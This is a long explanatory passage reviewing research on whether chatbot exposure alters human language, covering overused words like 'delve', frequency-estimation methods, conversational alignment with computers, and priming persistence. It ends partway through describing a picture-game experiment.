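# Does Exposure to Chatbots Change How People Write and Speak?

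## What would count as a chatbot changing someone's language?

People keep changing how they use their own language throughout life. They pick up words from colleagues and phrases from books, and their accents can shift after they move to another region. Linguists have long studied how this happens between people. Since 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, many people have also spent part of their day reading computer-generated text. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers questions in fluent sentences. It runs on a large language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word.

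Chatbot prose has distinctive patterns. The best-known example is the verb "delve", which appeared in scientific abstracts far more often in 2023 and 2024 than before. Most observers attribute the increase to scientists using ChatGPT to write. A separate claim is that people who read a lot of chatbot prose start to write and speak that way themselves, even when they aren't using a chatbot. Evidence that machine-written text is in circulation, however plentiful, doesn't show that anyone's own habits have changed.

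### From a polished abstract to a changed language

In *direct insertion*, machine-written wording enters a text without becoming part of the writer's habits. For example, a scientist might ask ChatGPT to polish a draft abstract, then submit it with "we look into" changed to "we delve into." Her own vocabulary may not have changed at all. To show direct insertion, a researcher needs little more than the text before and after the edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with a model had half as many pronouns as people's own, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. People who revised essays by hand typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

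Now suppose the scientist chats with the bot about a photograph. The bot writes "mug" where she would normally say "cup", and she answers with "mug" too. "Mug" and "cup" are *variants*, two ways of saying the same thing, and her shift towards her partner's variant is *convergence*. Some of that shift may only be *priming*, an increased chance of using a word because one has just encountered it. Many people say "mug" anyway, so the evidence has to include a comparison. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 496 people that included one. The word the chatbot used from each pair was randomly assigned for each participant, so a difference between the groups in who said "mug" could be attributed to the chatbot.

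Showing a lasting personal habit takes stronger evidence. The scientist would have to say "mug" next week, to a friend, about a different mug. *Uptake* is the appearance of a feature in someone's own unaided language after exposure. It turns into a habit through *entrenchment*, the strengthening of a word or pattern in long-term memory through repeated exposure or use. A good test therefore measures a person's language without the chatbot, on a different topic and after a delay. It also needs a record of how the person talked beforehand, or a control group that was not exposed to the variant. A delay of a few minutes can rule out simple repetition of the last sentence, but a habit has to last for months to matter for a language.

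A chatbot could change a community's language if people who have never used one pick up its words from friends who have. The American sociolinguist William Labov uses the word *diffusion* for features that spread through contact, mainly between adults. Showing this kind of change requires data from many speakers over several years, with a baseline from before the chatbot's release and some comparison words that chatbots do not overuse. Ideally, the data should include people with no direct exposure, because a rise found only among heavy users would show that many individuals had changed their habits, not that the words had spread to others. Communities also differ in what they will accept. Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, argues that a language model changes the mix of variants a speaker meets, but speakers still choose whether to repeat a form, ignore it, or avoid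 it once it has started to sound like a machine.

Han also separates the spread of a form from a loss of variety. A word can become more common while people keep using all the alternatives. *Homogenisation*, a fall in the variety of language across a whole population, has to be measured separately, by checking whether people use the alternatives less evenly or whether different people's texts have grown more alike.

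The last kind of change is what Labov calls *transmission*, in which children acquire language from the generation before them. A form they acquire this way is no longer a borrowing for them. To show that a form from chatbots had been transmitted, linguists would need recordings of children, of the adults around them, and eventually of the same children grown up. The oldest children born since ChatGPT's release turned four in late November 2026, so nobody has such evidence yet.

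Language change need not follow these steps in order. Someone can come across "delve" in a colleague's AI-edited email without talking to a chatbot, and Han includes this route alongside direct use. The process can also stop at any step, and most words that people copy from a conversation partner presumably go no further than that conversation.

### Why published text cannot settle it

Published text is easy to collect, but it is hard to tell from it whether a chatbot has changed someone's language. Yakura and colleagues point out that a word ChatGPT favours can enter a written text without ever entering the writer's vocabulary.

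Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, estimate how much of the scientific writing on arXiv, an online repository of papers, comes from language models. For each word they extend the trend from before ChatGPT to the present and divide the frequency they observe by the frequency they would have expected. Call the result *r*. They then treat current text as a mixture of human writing, which follows the old trend, and machine writing. With a single model, that gives

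*r* = (1 − η) + η*k*

where η is the machine-written share and *k* is how many times more often the model uses the word than people do. Suppose a model uses some word five times as often as people, and the word has doubled in frequency. The equation then gives η = 0.25, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2: a quarter of the text is machine-written.

But the word's frequency would also double if no one used a chatbot and every author came to use the word twice as often. It could also double if machines wrote 10% of the text, using the word five times as often as people originally did, while people's own use rose by two thirds (0.9 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 5 ≈ 2). The frequency is the same in all three cases. Geng and colleagues hold human habits fixed, which is reasonable for estimating the use of tools, but it means their method can't show whether those habits changed. Counting more words doesn't help much unless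 people adopt a model's words in different proportions from those in which the model uses them.

Word counts can also understate chatbot use. An author may let a chatbot write the whole abstract and then delete "delve" by hand because it looks suspicious. The word becomes less frequent even though the author uses the chatbot as much as ever, and Han notes that researchers cannot use such data to distinguish this editing from people spontaneously avoiding the word.

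Researchers can separate a change in someone's own language from pasted chatbot text by studying what people write or say without access to a chatbot. They can continue an experiment after removing the chatbot, observe people as they write, or record unscripted speech. People can't paste text into a live conversation, but they can read from scripts and prepared notes, so studies of spoken English since 2022 have to screen their recordings for spontaneity.

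### What chatbot prose looks like

Researchers need a list of chatbot habits before they can look for them in people. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compiled one for English in *Do LLMs write like humans?* They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts and film scripts to academic articles. They gave six language models the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. The researchers then compared each model's output with the human author's second passage, using 66 grammatical and rhetorical features that the linguist Douglas Biber had drawn up to describe differences between kinds of text.

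The clearest result was for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. It used present participial clauses, which add an "-ing" verb after the main statement ("evading Show's heavy blows"), at 5.3 times the human rate. It used subject clauses beginning with "that", as in "That the plan failed surprised nobody", 2.6 times as often as humans did. It used nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness", at 2.1 times the human rate, and phrases joined by "and" at 1.9 times. It used passives with no stated agent only about half as often as humans did. The result is dense, noun-heavy prose, which the models wrote even though they had been given a sample of a different style. Larger models matched the sample no better than smaller ones.

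Differences in vocabulary are more conspicuous than differences in grammar. A *chatbot-favoured word* is one that a language model uses much more often than people do in comparable text. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, "tapestry" at 155 times and "intricate" at 119 times, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. None of these words is odd in a novel, but, as Reinhart and colleagues stress, they are odd in news reports and television scripts. A word that people seldom used in a given setting is a good tracer of chatbot influence. Grammar may matter more in the long run, but a rise in "-ing" clauses is much harder to attribute to a chatbot than a rise in "tapestry".

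The words that AI text overuses often have similar meanings across languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini, another OpenAI model, the beginnings of up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, and compared its continuations with the journalists' own. In English, "emphasize" occurred in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones, counting a twelve-word stretch of each. Verbs meaning to emphasise, stress or highlight were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns for importance or priority in 20, and adjectives like "innovative" in 18. Juzek suggests that the languages share one late stage of training, and that preferences learned mostly from English carry over to words of similar meaning in other languages.

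That finding comes from one company's models and holds less well for others. Juzek also ranked English words by how much Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini overuse them. The rank correlation with the GPT list (1 would mean the same order) was 0.85 for Haiku but only 0.46 for Gemini, so people who use Gemini heavily see a rather different set of overused words.

The suspected source of these habits is training on human feedback, a late stage in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, found no sign that the favoured words were common in the sorts of text that models plausibly learn from, or in any particular regional variety of English, and little to suggest that the models' design was responsible. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large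 Language Models*, tested the explanation more directly by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama. The version with feedback training used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the version without it. They then imitated the rating process with participants from countries in Africa and Asia like those where technology companies often recruit raters. Across 4,039 choices between two abstracts, participants picked the one richer in the suspect words 52.4% of the time, but only 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced". The overall preference is slight, so it could explain the overuse only if training magnified it many times over. The two Llama versions also differ in other ways, including training to follow instructions, so human feedback is the best-supported explanation but not an established one. Reinhart and colleagues' results fit it, since the Llama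 versions without this late training wrote much more like people.

### Putting a number on "delve"

Yakura and colleagues measure how strongly a model favours a word with the *log-odds ratio*. They take texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed, have a model polish or clarify them, and count how many texts contain the word before and after. They count texts, not occurrences, so an abstract with five "delves" scores the same as an abstract with one. If *p* is the share of texts that contain the word, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and

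log-odds ratio = ln[*p*(edited) / (1 − *p*(edited))] − ln[*p*(human) / (1 − *p*(human))]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Zero means that the edit left the word as common as before, and a negative value means that the model removed it more often than it added it. Without the logarithm one has the plain odds ratio, which is easier to picture.

If "delve" occurs in 1 of every 10,000 human abstracts, its odds are 1 to 9,999, or about 0.0001. Odds 380 times higher are about 0.038. A share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so "delve" would occur in 0.038/1.038, or about 3.66%, of the edited abstracts. That is 366 times the human share, so for a rare word the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the shares. For a common word the two ratios differ widely. If half of all human abstracts contained the word, odds 380 times higher would put it in 99.7% of the edited ones, less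 than double the human share.

The figure of 380 is real. It is what Yakura and colleagues measured for "delve" when GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, revised arXiv abstracts. Later OpenAI models brought it down sharply:

| Model that edited the abstracts | Odds ratio for "delve" | Log-odds ratio | Share of edited abstracts with "delve", if 1 in 10,000 human ones has it |
|---|---|---|---|
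| GPT-3.5-turbo | about 380 | 5.9 | 3.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | about 100 | 4.6 | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | about 40 | 3.7 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | about 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.007% |

GPT-5 used "delve" a little less than the scientists did, and most of the other signature words had also returned to ordinary levels. The last column is only an illustration, because it depends on the starting share. The odds ratios also depend on the kind of text. For example, people hardly ever write "underscore" in school essays, but GPT models added it to both essays and abstracts, so its ratio is higher for essays.

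### The newest models

By 2026 "delve" was a marker of older chatbots. Fast Company (2026) quoted Strakhov, who built Slop Tells, a tracker of machine-sounding phrases, as finding the word "absent from every current model". Other words have replaced it. When Geng and colleagues asked recent models to write titles for real abstracts, GPT-5 nano and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek often used "via" and "beyond", and from 2025 both words appeared more often than expected in actual arXiv titles. Every model they tested except GPT-5 nano uses "furthermore" heavily. Most models also use "the" and "of" less than people do, a difference few readers would notice.

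The change in chatbots' own style goes beyond single words. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, had six models write essays from the same prompts that other researchers had given to six models of 2024. The 2026 set included GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all small, fast versions from late 2025 or early 2026. They then analyzed the 150 most frequent words in essays on health misinformation. The contrast that accounted for the most variation, 37.6% of the total, lined up with the models' age, though the analysis had no information about dates. The newer essays were marked by "because", "truth", "real", "is" and "not", and the older ones by "individuals", "informed", "significant" and "promoting". Mistral Nemo was the only model in the 2026 set that grouped with the 2024 models, and it dates from mid-2024. The newer prose is more direct and argues more,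 while the older prose used more cautious noun phrases.

Newer models do not all sound alike. Claude Haiku 4.5 used contractions such as "don't" and "it's" about 30,600 times per million words, and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,200 times. Haiku opened 46% of its essays with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Rudnicka and Juzek compare each model's profile to an idiolect, the speech habits of a single person. But Geng and colleagues found that automatic classifiers struggle to identify which of several models produced a text. Both results could hold if models are easier to tell apart in longer samples, since Rudnicka and Juzek used samples of 10,000 words and Geng and colleagues used single abstracts. A reader of one short email probably has little chance of recognising the model, whereas someone who talks to the same chatbot every day sees much more of its writing.

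The evidence on grammar is less settled. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares models from 2023 and 2025 and finds that the newer ones vary their sentence structures less and use more modifiers, more participial phrases and more nouns joined together. They also include fewer names, dates and measurements. Rudnicka and Juzek, however, found that "and" was characteristic of the older models. Differences in models and writing tasks may explain the disagreement, but it is a reason not to treat chatbots as having one style that people could be absorbing.

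For about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, GPT-3.5 was the dominant model, and millions of people encountered the same overused words at once. Since then, exposure has depended on which chatbot a person uses and in which year. This makes a common influence harder to trace, but it also allows a test, which Han sets out as a prediction. When an update abruptly changes how often a model uses a word, the people who use that model should shift in the same direction some time later, and those with more exposure should shift further. If people regularly change before the model does, the model is not the cause. The test needs speech or unaided writing, because published text can include the model's own output, whose wording would change on the day of the update.

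## Do people copy the wording of a conversation partner, and do they copy machines too?

When people talk to each other, their wording tends to converge, usually without either of them noticing. In 1982 the psychologists Willem Levelt and Stephanie Kelter telephoned Dutch shopkeepers to ask when they closed. Shopkeepers who heard "At what time does your shop close?" tended to answer "At 5 o'clock", while those who heard "What time does your shop close?" tended to answer "5 o'clock". Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, review many such findings for accent, speech rate, grammar and word choice. ("Alignment" is the psychologists' usual name for convergence.)

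Someone who uses a chatbot every day has many extra conversations in which they could copy their partner's wording. Whether they do depends partly on why people copy each other. Psychologists have three main explanations, which lead to different expectations about whether people copy machines too.

### Why partners come to talk alike

Pickering and Garrod (2004), in *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, argue that convergence is largely automatic and driven by priming. Understanding the word "sofa" activates a listener's memory of it. The activation takes a while to fade, so when she speaks, "sofa" comes to mind more easily than "couch". Grammatical patterns work the same way. Convergence in grammar or pronunciation also encourages convergence in meaning, until the partners share what Pickering and Garrod call a situation model, a common picture of who and what they are discussing.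 If this is right, people should match a computer's language as much as a person's, as long as they pay both the same attention.

In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark offered an explanation based more on cooperation. They had one person describe cards so that another could arrange them in the same way. When the cards showed several kinds of shoe, "shoe" was too vague, so pairs settled on names such as "pennyloafer". People often kept saying "pennyloafer" even when a later set contained only one shoe. Brennan and Clark call such a temporary agreement on how to see and name a thing a conceptual pact. These pacts vary between pairs, and in one of their studies, two separate pairs had only a 10% chance of choosing the same term for the same object. Metzing and Brennan, in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, found that a listener has trouble when the partner who made the agreement drops the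 agreed name.

One explanation is that people reuse a partner's word because they know the partner understands it. If so, they should match a computer's wording more than a person's when they believe the computer understands less. But a shared name depends on both partners, so it should last only if the machine keeps using it too.

The social psychologist Howard Giles developed a third explanation, accommodation theory, in the 1970s. It holds that people make their speech more like that of people whose approval they want and less like that of people they want to keep at a distance. Speakers with a strong need for approval, for example, adapt their loudness and pauses more than others do. Copying can also bring material rewards. In an experiment that Branigan and colleagues describe, waitresses received larger tips when they repeated customers' orders word for word than when they paraphrased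 them. Under this theory, convergence with a machine depends on whether people treat it as a social partner. Laboratory studies suggest that they do to some extent, since people avoided criticising a computer directly and worked harder for one that had helped them earlier. The theory therefore predicts some convergence with machines, but at most as much as with people, because people have no obvious reason to seek a computer's approval more than a person's.

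One conversation can involve all three causes. To tell them apart, researchers keep the partner's behaviour the same and change only who the participants believe the partner is.

### The experiments behind the theories

Simon Garrod and Anthony Anderson (1987) had pairs play a cooperative maze game in which the players took turns describing their positions. If one player said "I'm two along, four up", her partner tended to say something like "I'm one along, five up". If she said "I'm at B4", he tended to say "I'm at A5". The partners shared a way of describing the maze as well as words. They also came to agree on what the words meant, such as which corner to count from. They rarely discussed these choices, and when they did explicitly agree on a term, they often ended up using another one.

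Partners who use the same word may not mean the same thing by it, though. Garrod and Clark (1993) found that children would adopt a partner's word, such as "square", but use it for something different, and so misunderstood each other.

Players in the maze game need to understand each other to win, so they may converge for their partner's sake. In Kathryn Bock's 1986 experiments, participants repeated a sentence aloud and then described an unrelated picture, and they tended to reuse the grammatical pattern of the sentence they had just repeated. They had no partner to help or please, so the result counts in favour of priming.

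Branigan, Pickering and Cleland (2000) had people talk with a partner again while keeping, as Pickering and Garrod point out, the same degree of control as Bock. Two people took turns describing picture cards and finding the card the other had described. One of them secretly worked with the researchers and followed a script. English has two patterns for describing someone giving something to someone else, as in "the pirate giving the book to the swimmer" and "the pirate giving the swimmer the book". According to *How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (Knoeferle, Möller and colleagues, 2025), participants used the pattern they had just heard in about 80% of their descriptions when they needed the same verb, and in 65% when they needed a different one.

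Someone unaffected by priming would match the script about 50% of the time, even if she preferred one pattern. If she said "to the swimmer" 70% of the time regardless of what she heard, she would match 70% of the scripted sentences with that pattern and 30% of the others, which averages 50% if the script uses both patterns equally often. Hearing a pattern therefore added about 15 percentage points, and repeating the verb doubled that to 30.

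In a later experiment with three-person conversations, people who only listened to a description also tended to copy its grammar, though less than the person it was addressed to. Reading a chatbot's text in a colleague's email could similarly affect how people write, but less than using the chatbot themselves.

### Matching a computer's words

People were matching computers' words long before chatbots wrote fluently. In "Wizard of Oz" experiments that Brennan reported in 1996, participants asked a database questions through what they believed was a computer, while a person secretly produced the replies. Sometimes the "computer" used a different word for something a participant had just named. Even when it did not question the participant's word, participants adopted the new one in 25 to 80% of cases, depending on the condition.

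*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) tested whether people's beliefs about a partner affect how much they copy its words. In five experiments, participants and their partners took turns naming pictures and choosing the picture the other had named. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was a computer, but every partner followed a script. Participants tended to repeat their partner's words in both typing and speech. They did so more when told the partner was a computer, and more with a computer presented as less capable than with one presented as more capable.

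Branigan and colleagues' 2010 review describes an earlier experiment of the same kind. Participants twice called an object by its usual name, such as "bench", and saw each time that their partner had understood. The partner then used an unusual name, such as "seat". Participants switched to the unusual name 67% of the time with a "computer" and 15% of the time with a "person". Another experiment varied only the start-up screen. Some participants saw a "Basic version" with a 1987 copyright date, and others saw an "Advanced version: Professional edition" with the current year. The program behaved identically in both cases, but people matched its words more when they had seen the "Basic" screen.

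The best explanation for these differences is that people choose words they expect a limited partner to understand, and are slow to revise that expectation for a machine. When participants were told that a human partner was not a native speaker, they matched that partner's words more, but the extra matching disappeared once the partner showed an understanding of the participants' own word. With a supposed computer, the extra matching continued despite the same evidence. Priming alone can't explain the differences, because everyone saw the same words, and the wish to be liked gives people no reason to copy a computer more than a person.

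The evidence on grammar is more mixed. In a picture-description game from 2003, participants copied the sentence patterns of a "computer" and a "person" equally when the verbs differed, as priming predicts. They copied the "computer" more only when the verb was the same. Branigan and colleagues suggest that repeating the verb, with the typed text still on the screen, made participants aware that they had a choice. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes spoken experiments in which people matched a computer's grammar and word choice no more than a person's. A robotic voice didn't change this, even though listeners had rated it less competent than a more human-sounding one. People therefore match machines more than they match other people in some settings but not all, while ordinary matching occurs in almost all settings.

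In *Rapid Lexical Alignment to a Conversational Agent*, Ostrand, Ferreira and Piorkowski (2023) studied how quickly people copy an agent's words. They had 120 students order office supplies with a simulated agent. In each of six rounds, the agent named eight objects for the student to find in a catalogue, and then the student named the same eight objects for the agent. For 23 of the 48 objects, the agent always used the less common of two names, such as "sofa" for "couch". Thirty students skipped the catalogue phase, so they never saw the agent's names, and they chose the less common name 21.7% of the time.

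Among students who had seen the names, the figure was 66.5% when the agent accepted both words, 72.2% when it accepted "couch" only half the time, and 76.4% when it accepted only "sofa". The matching appeared in the first third of the session and did not grow.

Seeing the agent's words added about 45 points, and the threat of being misunderstood added another 10. Ostrand and colleagues conclude that people arrive expecting an agent to understand little. They also think priming is unlikely to be the full explanation, because about seven other objects came between hearing a name and using it, and because the agent's reactions made a difference. But those reactions account only for the 10 points. Priming could still explain much of the 45, and the experiment had no human partner for comparison. People might well adopt a human seller's names too when ordering from a catalogue.

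### Conversations with ChatGPT

None of these experiments used a modern chatbot. If people match a computer's wording more because they think it understands little, the extra matching should shrink with a chatbot that can discuss almost anything.

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found roughly that in real conversations with ChatGPT. The conversations were in eight languages and came from users who had agreed to share them. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Blevins scored each side's use of common nouns and of function words, small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "not". For a feature *t*, the score is

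convergence = P(reply contains *t*, given that the previous message contains *t*) − P(reply contains *t*)

Suppose 30% of users' messages contain a negation, and the share rises to 38.1% when the chatbot's previous message contained one. The score would be 0.081, which is the actual figure for English-speaking users and negation, though the 30% is invented. Averaged over many features, the English scores were:

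| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT user, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| ChatGPT, to its user | 0.068 | 0.442 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People in technical-support chats | 0.020 to 0.022 | 0.103 to 0.104 |

Users matched ChatGPT about as much as people match one another, while ChatGPT matched its users far more. Blevins suggests that once a machine writes coherently, people unconsciously converge with it as they do with a person.

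Message length complicates the comparison of function words. The score equals the share of previous messages *without* the feature, multiplied by how much more often replies contain it when the previous message did than when it didn't. Chatbot messages are long and almost always contain "the" and "of", which pushes users' scores for these words towards zero however much they are copying. The table may therefore understate how far users converge with ChatGPT on function words. Nouns are less affected by length, but a user who asks a second question about a recipe will say "recipe" again because the topic is the same. Blevins tried to limit this by choosing nouns with synonyms where possible. Users can also paste part of an answer into their next question, which is direct insertion but would still count as matching.

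In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) tested whether users' wording becomes more like a chatbot's as a conversation goes on. In 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, each with at least five exchanges, they compared the mix of function words in each user message with that in the chatbot's previous message and in a random chatbot message from another conversation. Users' wording was closer to the previous message than to the random one, and this difference grew by about 0.004 per turn on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o adapted strongly to users' wording in its first reply, then stayed at about that level.

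The users' drift was small. Similarity rose over time in only 50.2% of conversations, so the overall upward trend came from the rises being slightly larger than the falls. The drift came entirely from words like "I" and "you", and some of it may not be copying. Chen and colleagues found that people in a collection of American telephone calls said "I" less as a call went on. GPT-4o rarely uses "I", so a user who also said "I" less over time would grow more like the chatbot without being influenced by it.

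The chatbot's strong tendency to match its user's wording may even work against the spread of chatbot words. Branigan and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that when a computer repeats a word the user has just chosen, it reinforces that word and makes the user more likely to say it again. A chatbot that keeps repeating people's own nouns would therefore strengthen the vocabulary they already had.

### Sharing words without sharing a shorthand

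Agreeing on a name for something that has none is harder than adopting a partner's word when both people already know what it refers to. Psychologists study this with tangrams, figures made of simple geometrical shapes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example from this research in which a speaker first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". After several rounds, the description had become "the ice skater".

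Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) ran this game with people and GPT-5 in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions: just not with each other*. Two partners saw the same ten figures. One described a figure, the other picked it out, and they swapped roles after every turn. Each figure came up five times over 50 turns. The researchers kept data from 109 students, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a program, and also paired GPT-5 with a copy of itself.

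To measure overlap, the researchers counted the words that two successive descriptions of a figure had in common, then divided by the number of different words in the two together. "The ice skater" and "the skater leaning left" share two of five words, which gives 0.4.

| Pair | Correct choices, start to end | Words per description | Word overlap | Descriptions by analogy ("the ice skater") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
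| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 68% |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% to 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 | 24% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | about twice that of two people at the end | 5% |

Pairs of people developed a shorthand for the figures. Pairs of GPT-5 copies also developed stable descriptions, but these were very long and mostly in terms of triangles and diamonds. Pairs of one person and GPT-5 improved a little but never did as well as the other two kinds of pair. The person would offer a short name, and GPT-5 often failed to adopt it.

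Jones and colleagues consider several reasons. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, which may have removed the pressure to shorten them. In a 1991 experiment by Brennan, people asked longer questions when their partner gave longer answers, whether they believed the partner was a person or a computer. The longer messages to GPT-5 could therefore be a form of convergence. If so, matching the machine's style got in the way of developing a shorthand. GPT-5 also changed its descriptions for human partners no less after they had worked than after they had failed. In every other combination, descriptions changed less after a success.

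In a second experiment, the researchers removed these obstacles by instructing GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages to people were now as short as those in human pairs, and it kept more closely to descriptions that had worked. Accuracy improved, and 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12% under the original instructions. Yet mixed pairs still made more mistakes than human pairs and reused fewer of each other's words. In the researchers' trial runs, two copies of GPT-5 under the same instructions were brief and accurate. Jones and colleagues suspect, but did not test directly, that the remaining gap comes from how the partners see the figures. Two people, or two copies of one model, will probably agree that a shape looks like a leaping dancer, but a person and a model may not.

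This helps to explain how people can copy a machine's words and still fail to develop a shorthand with it. The students in Ostrand and colleagues' study only had to adopt "sofa", a word they already knew for an object that both sides identified in the same way, and they could do this without the machine adapting to them. A new name for a tangram works only if both sides see the same likeness and keep using the name. ChatGPT's high noun scores in Blevins's data don't contradict this, since a chatbot can repeat the user's last noun without keeping the same name for an object over 50 turns.

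Other studies mostly agree about human-AI pairs. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, recorded 356 dialogues from 89 pairs that matched pictures of objects without obvious names. Human-AI pairs again failed to develop shared names. Unlike Jones and colleagues, they found that pairs of models also failed and became less accurate over the rounds. This may be partly because one partner gave all the descriptions in their game. Hua and Artzi (2024), as summarised in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026), tested five models that can process images and found that none spontaneously shortened its descriptions or adapted to its partner.

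This behaviour depends on training. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru and colleagues trained models in simulated games that rewarded successful communication and short messages. The trained models developed short shared names with human partners, although the model was always the speaker and the person always the listener.

Chatbots are weak at this kind of cooperation, but that does little to stop the words they use most from spreading. Fluent readers already know what "delve" and "intricate" mean, so they can pick these words up from a chatbot without first having to agree with it on a meaning.

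## Does a borrowed word stay after the conversation ends?

Someone who says "sofa" because a chatbot just used the word may soon go back to "couch". If the conversation only made "sofa" come to mind more easily for a few moments, the effect ends when she turns to something else. If it slightly changed what she has learned about how people talk, part of the effect should remain, and later conversations could add to it. Psychologists have mostly tested these two possibilities with sentence patterns. More recently, a few researchers have removed the chatbot and studied the language people produce without it.

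### How an echo could become a habit

If priming is only fading activation, it can't cause lasting change. In one influential model of speech production, 87% of the activation is gone after one second and all of it after two. On that model, an echo would vanish as soon as the speaker said something different. Levelt and Kelter, who telephoned the Dutch shopkeepers, saw signs of this. People were less likely to match the form of a question when even a single clause came before the answer.

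Bock and Griffin (2000), in *The Persistence of Structural Priming*, measured how fast the effect fades. They used the task from Bock's 1986 experiments, presented to students as a memory test. A student might repeat the passive sentence "The car's windshield was struck by a brick" and later describe a picture of an alarm clock waking a boy. Bock and Griffin varied how many unrelated sentences the student repeated in between. They did the same with the two ways of describing giving ("an apple to a teacher" and "a teacher an apple").

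The table shows how many percentage points more often students used the "to" pattern or the passive after repeating a sentence of that kind than after repeating its alternative.

| Pattern | No sentence in between | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving "to", first experiment | 5 | 12 | 14 | – | – |
| Giving "to", second experiment | 12 | – | – | 7 | 10 |
| Passive, first experiment | 6 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
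| Passive, second experiment | 16 | – | – | −5 | 5 |

The effect on the giving pattern didn't shrink steadily, and it was still there after ten sentences. The results for passives were much less consistent. Bock and Griffin conclude that the persistence fits learning better than fading activation, and they suggest that priming might help change a language over its history. At the first experiment's pace of about six seconds per sentence, though, ten sentences take only a little over a minute.

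Chang, Dell and Bock (2006), in *Becoming Syntactic*, proposed a mechanism for this kind of learning. They built a small neural network that learns to produce sentences by predicting the next word, comparing its prediction with the actual word, and adjusting its connections to reduce the difference. They suggested that children could learn grammar this way and that the process continues throughout adulthood. Every sentence an adult understands would then make a tiny adjustment, which would produce priming. The network reproduced most of what psychologists knew about structural priming in adults, as well as important findings about how children learn grammar.

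A one-line simplification conveys the principle. Let *p* be a speaker's chance of using a pattern, and let *x* be 1 when she meets that pattern and 0 when she meets the alternative. After each encounter,

new *p* = *p* + *a*(*x* − *p*)

where *a* is a small learning rate, here an invented 0.02. A speaker who uses the pattern 30% of the time moves to 31.4% after meeting it once. Someone who already uses it 90% of the time moves only to 90.2%, because the pattern hardly surprised him. After 50 encounters in a row, the first speaker would reach about 75%. But if she then returns to friends who use the pattern 30% of the time, another 50 encounters would bring her back to about 46% on average. On this account, a chatbot's influence wears off because other people keep supplying evidence against it. It would last only if she kept using the chatbot or if the people around her changed too.

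Several findings support the learning account. T. Florian Jaeger and Neal Snider reported in 2013 that surprising patterns prime more strongly, as the formula implies. Victor Ferreira and colleagues found in 2008 that people with amnesia, who quickly forget the sentences they have heard, still reuse their grammar. Bock, Dell and colleagues (2007), in *Persistent structural priming from language comprehension to language production*, found that priming also persisted when people had only listened to the sentences. That makes it plausible that people could learn patterns just by reading chatbot answers.

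In experiments that Michael Kaschak and his colleagues published in 2011, people produced sentences under conditions that favoured one of the two giving patterns, and they still leaned towards it a week later. In a 2014 follow-up, the preference carried over from completing written sentences to describing pictures when people did both tasks in one session, but not when the tasks were a week apart. A habit picked up while typing to a chatbot might therefore return in the next chat but never appear in spoken conversation.

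Evidence about grammatical patterns doesn't automatically apply to words. In 2008, Robert Hartsuiker and colleagues showed that people copy a sentence's structure more when the verb is repeated, but that this extra copying disappears quickly while the rest persists. Memory for the particular words of a sentence may therefore fade faster than the adjustment to its grammar. Lasting change in word use is usually explained by entrenchment, which is a matter of degree. A word can become slightly more entrenched in a person's memory without her ever preferring it to her old one.

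### A picture game with a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues say that a short conversation with a chatbot entrenched its words in people's vocabulary. They base this on their preregistered experiment with 496 people, whom they recruited in April 2026 through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. Participants were about 40 years old on average, 91% spoke English as their first language, and 96% had used a chatbot before.

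The researchers chose 18 pairs of everyday synonyms, including "mug" and "cup", "repair" and "fix", and "glossy" and "shiny". They randomly assigned nine pairs to each participant and randomly selected which word from each pair the chatbot would use.

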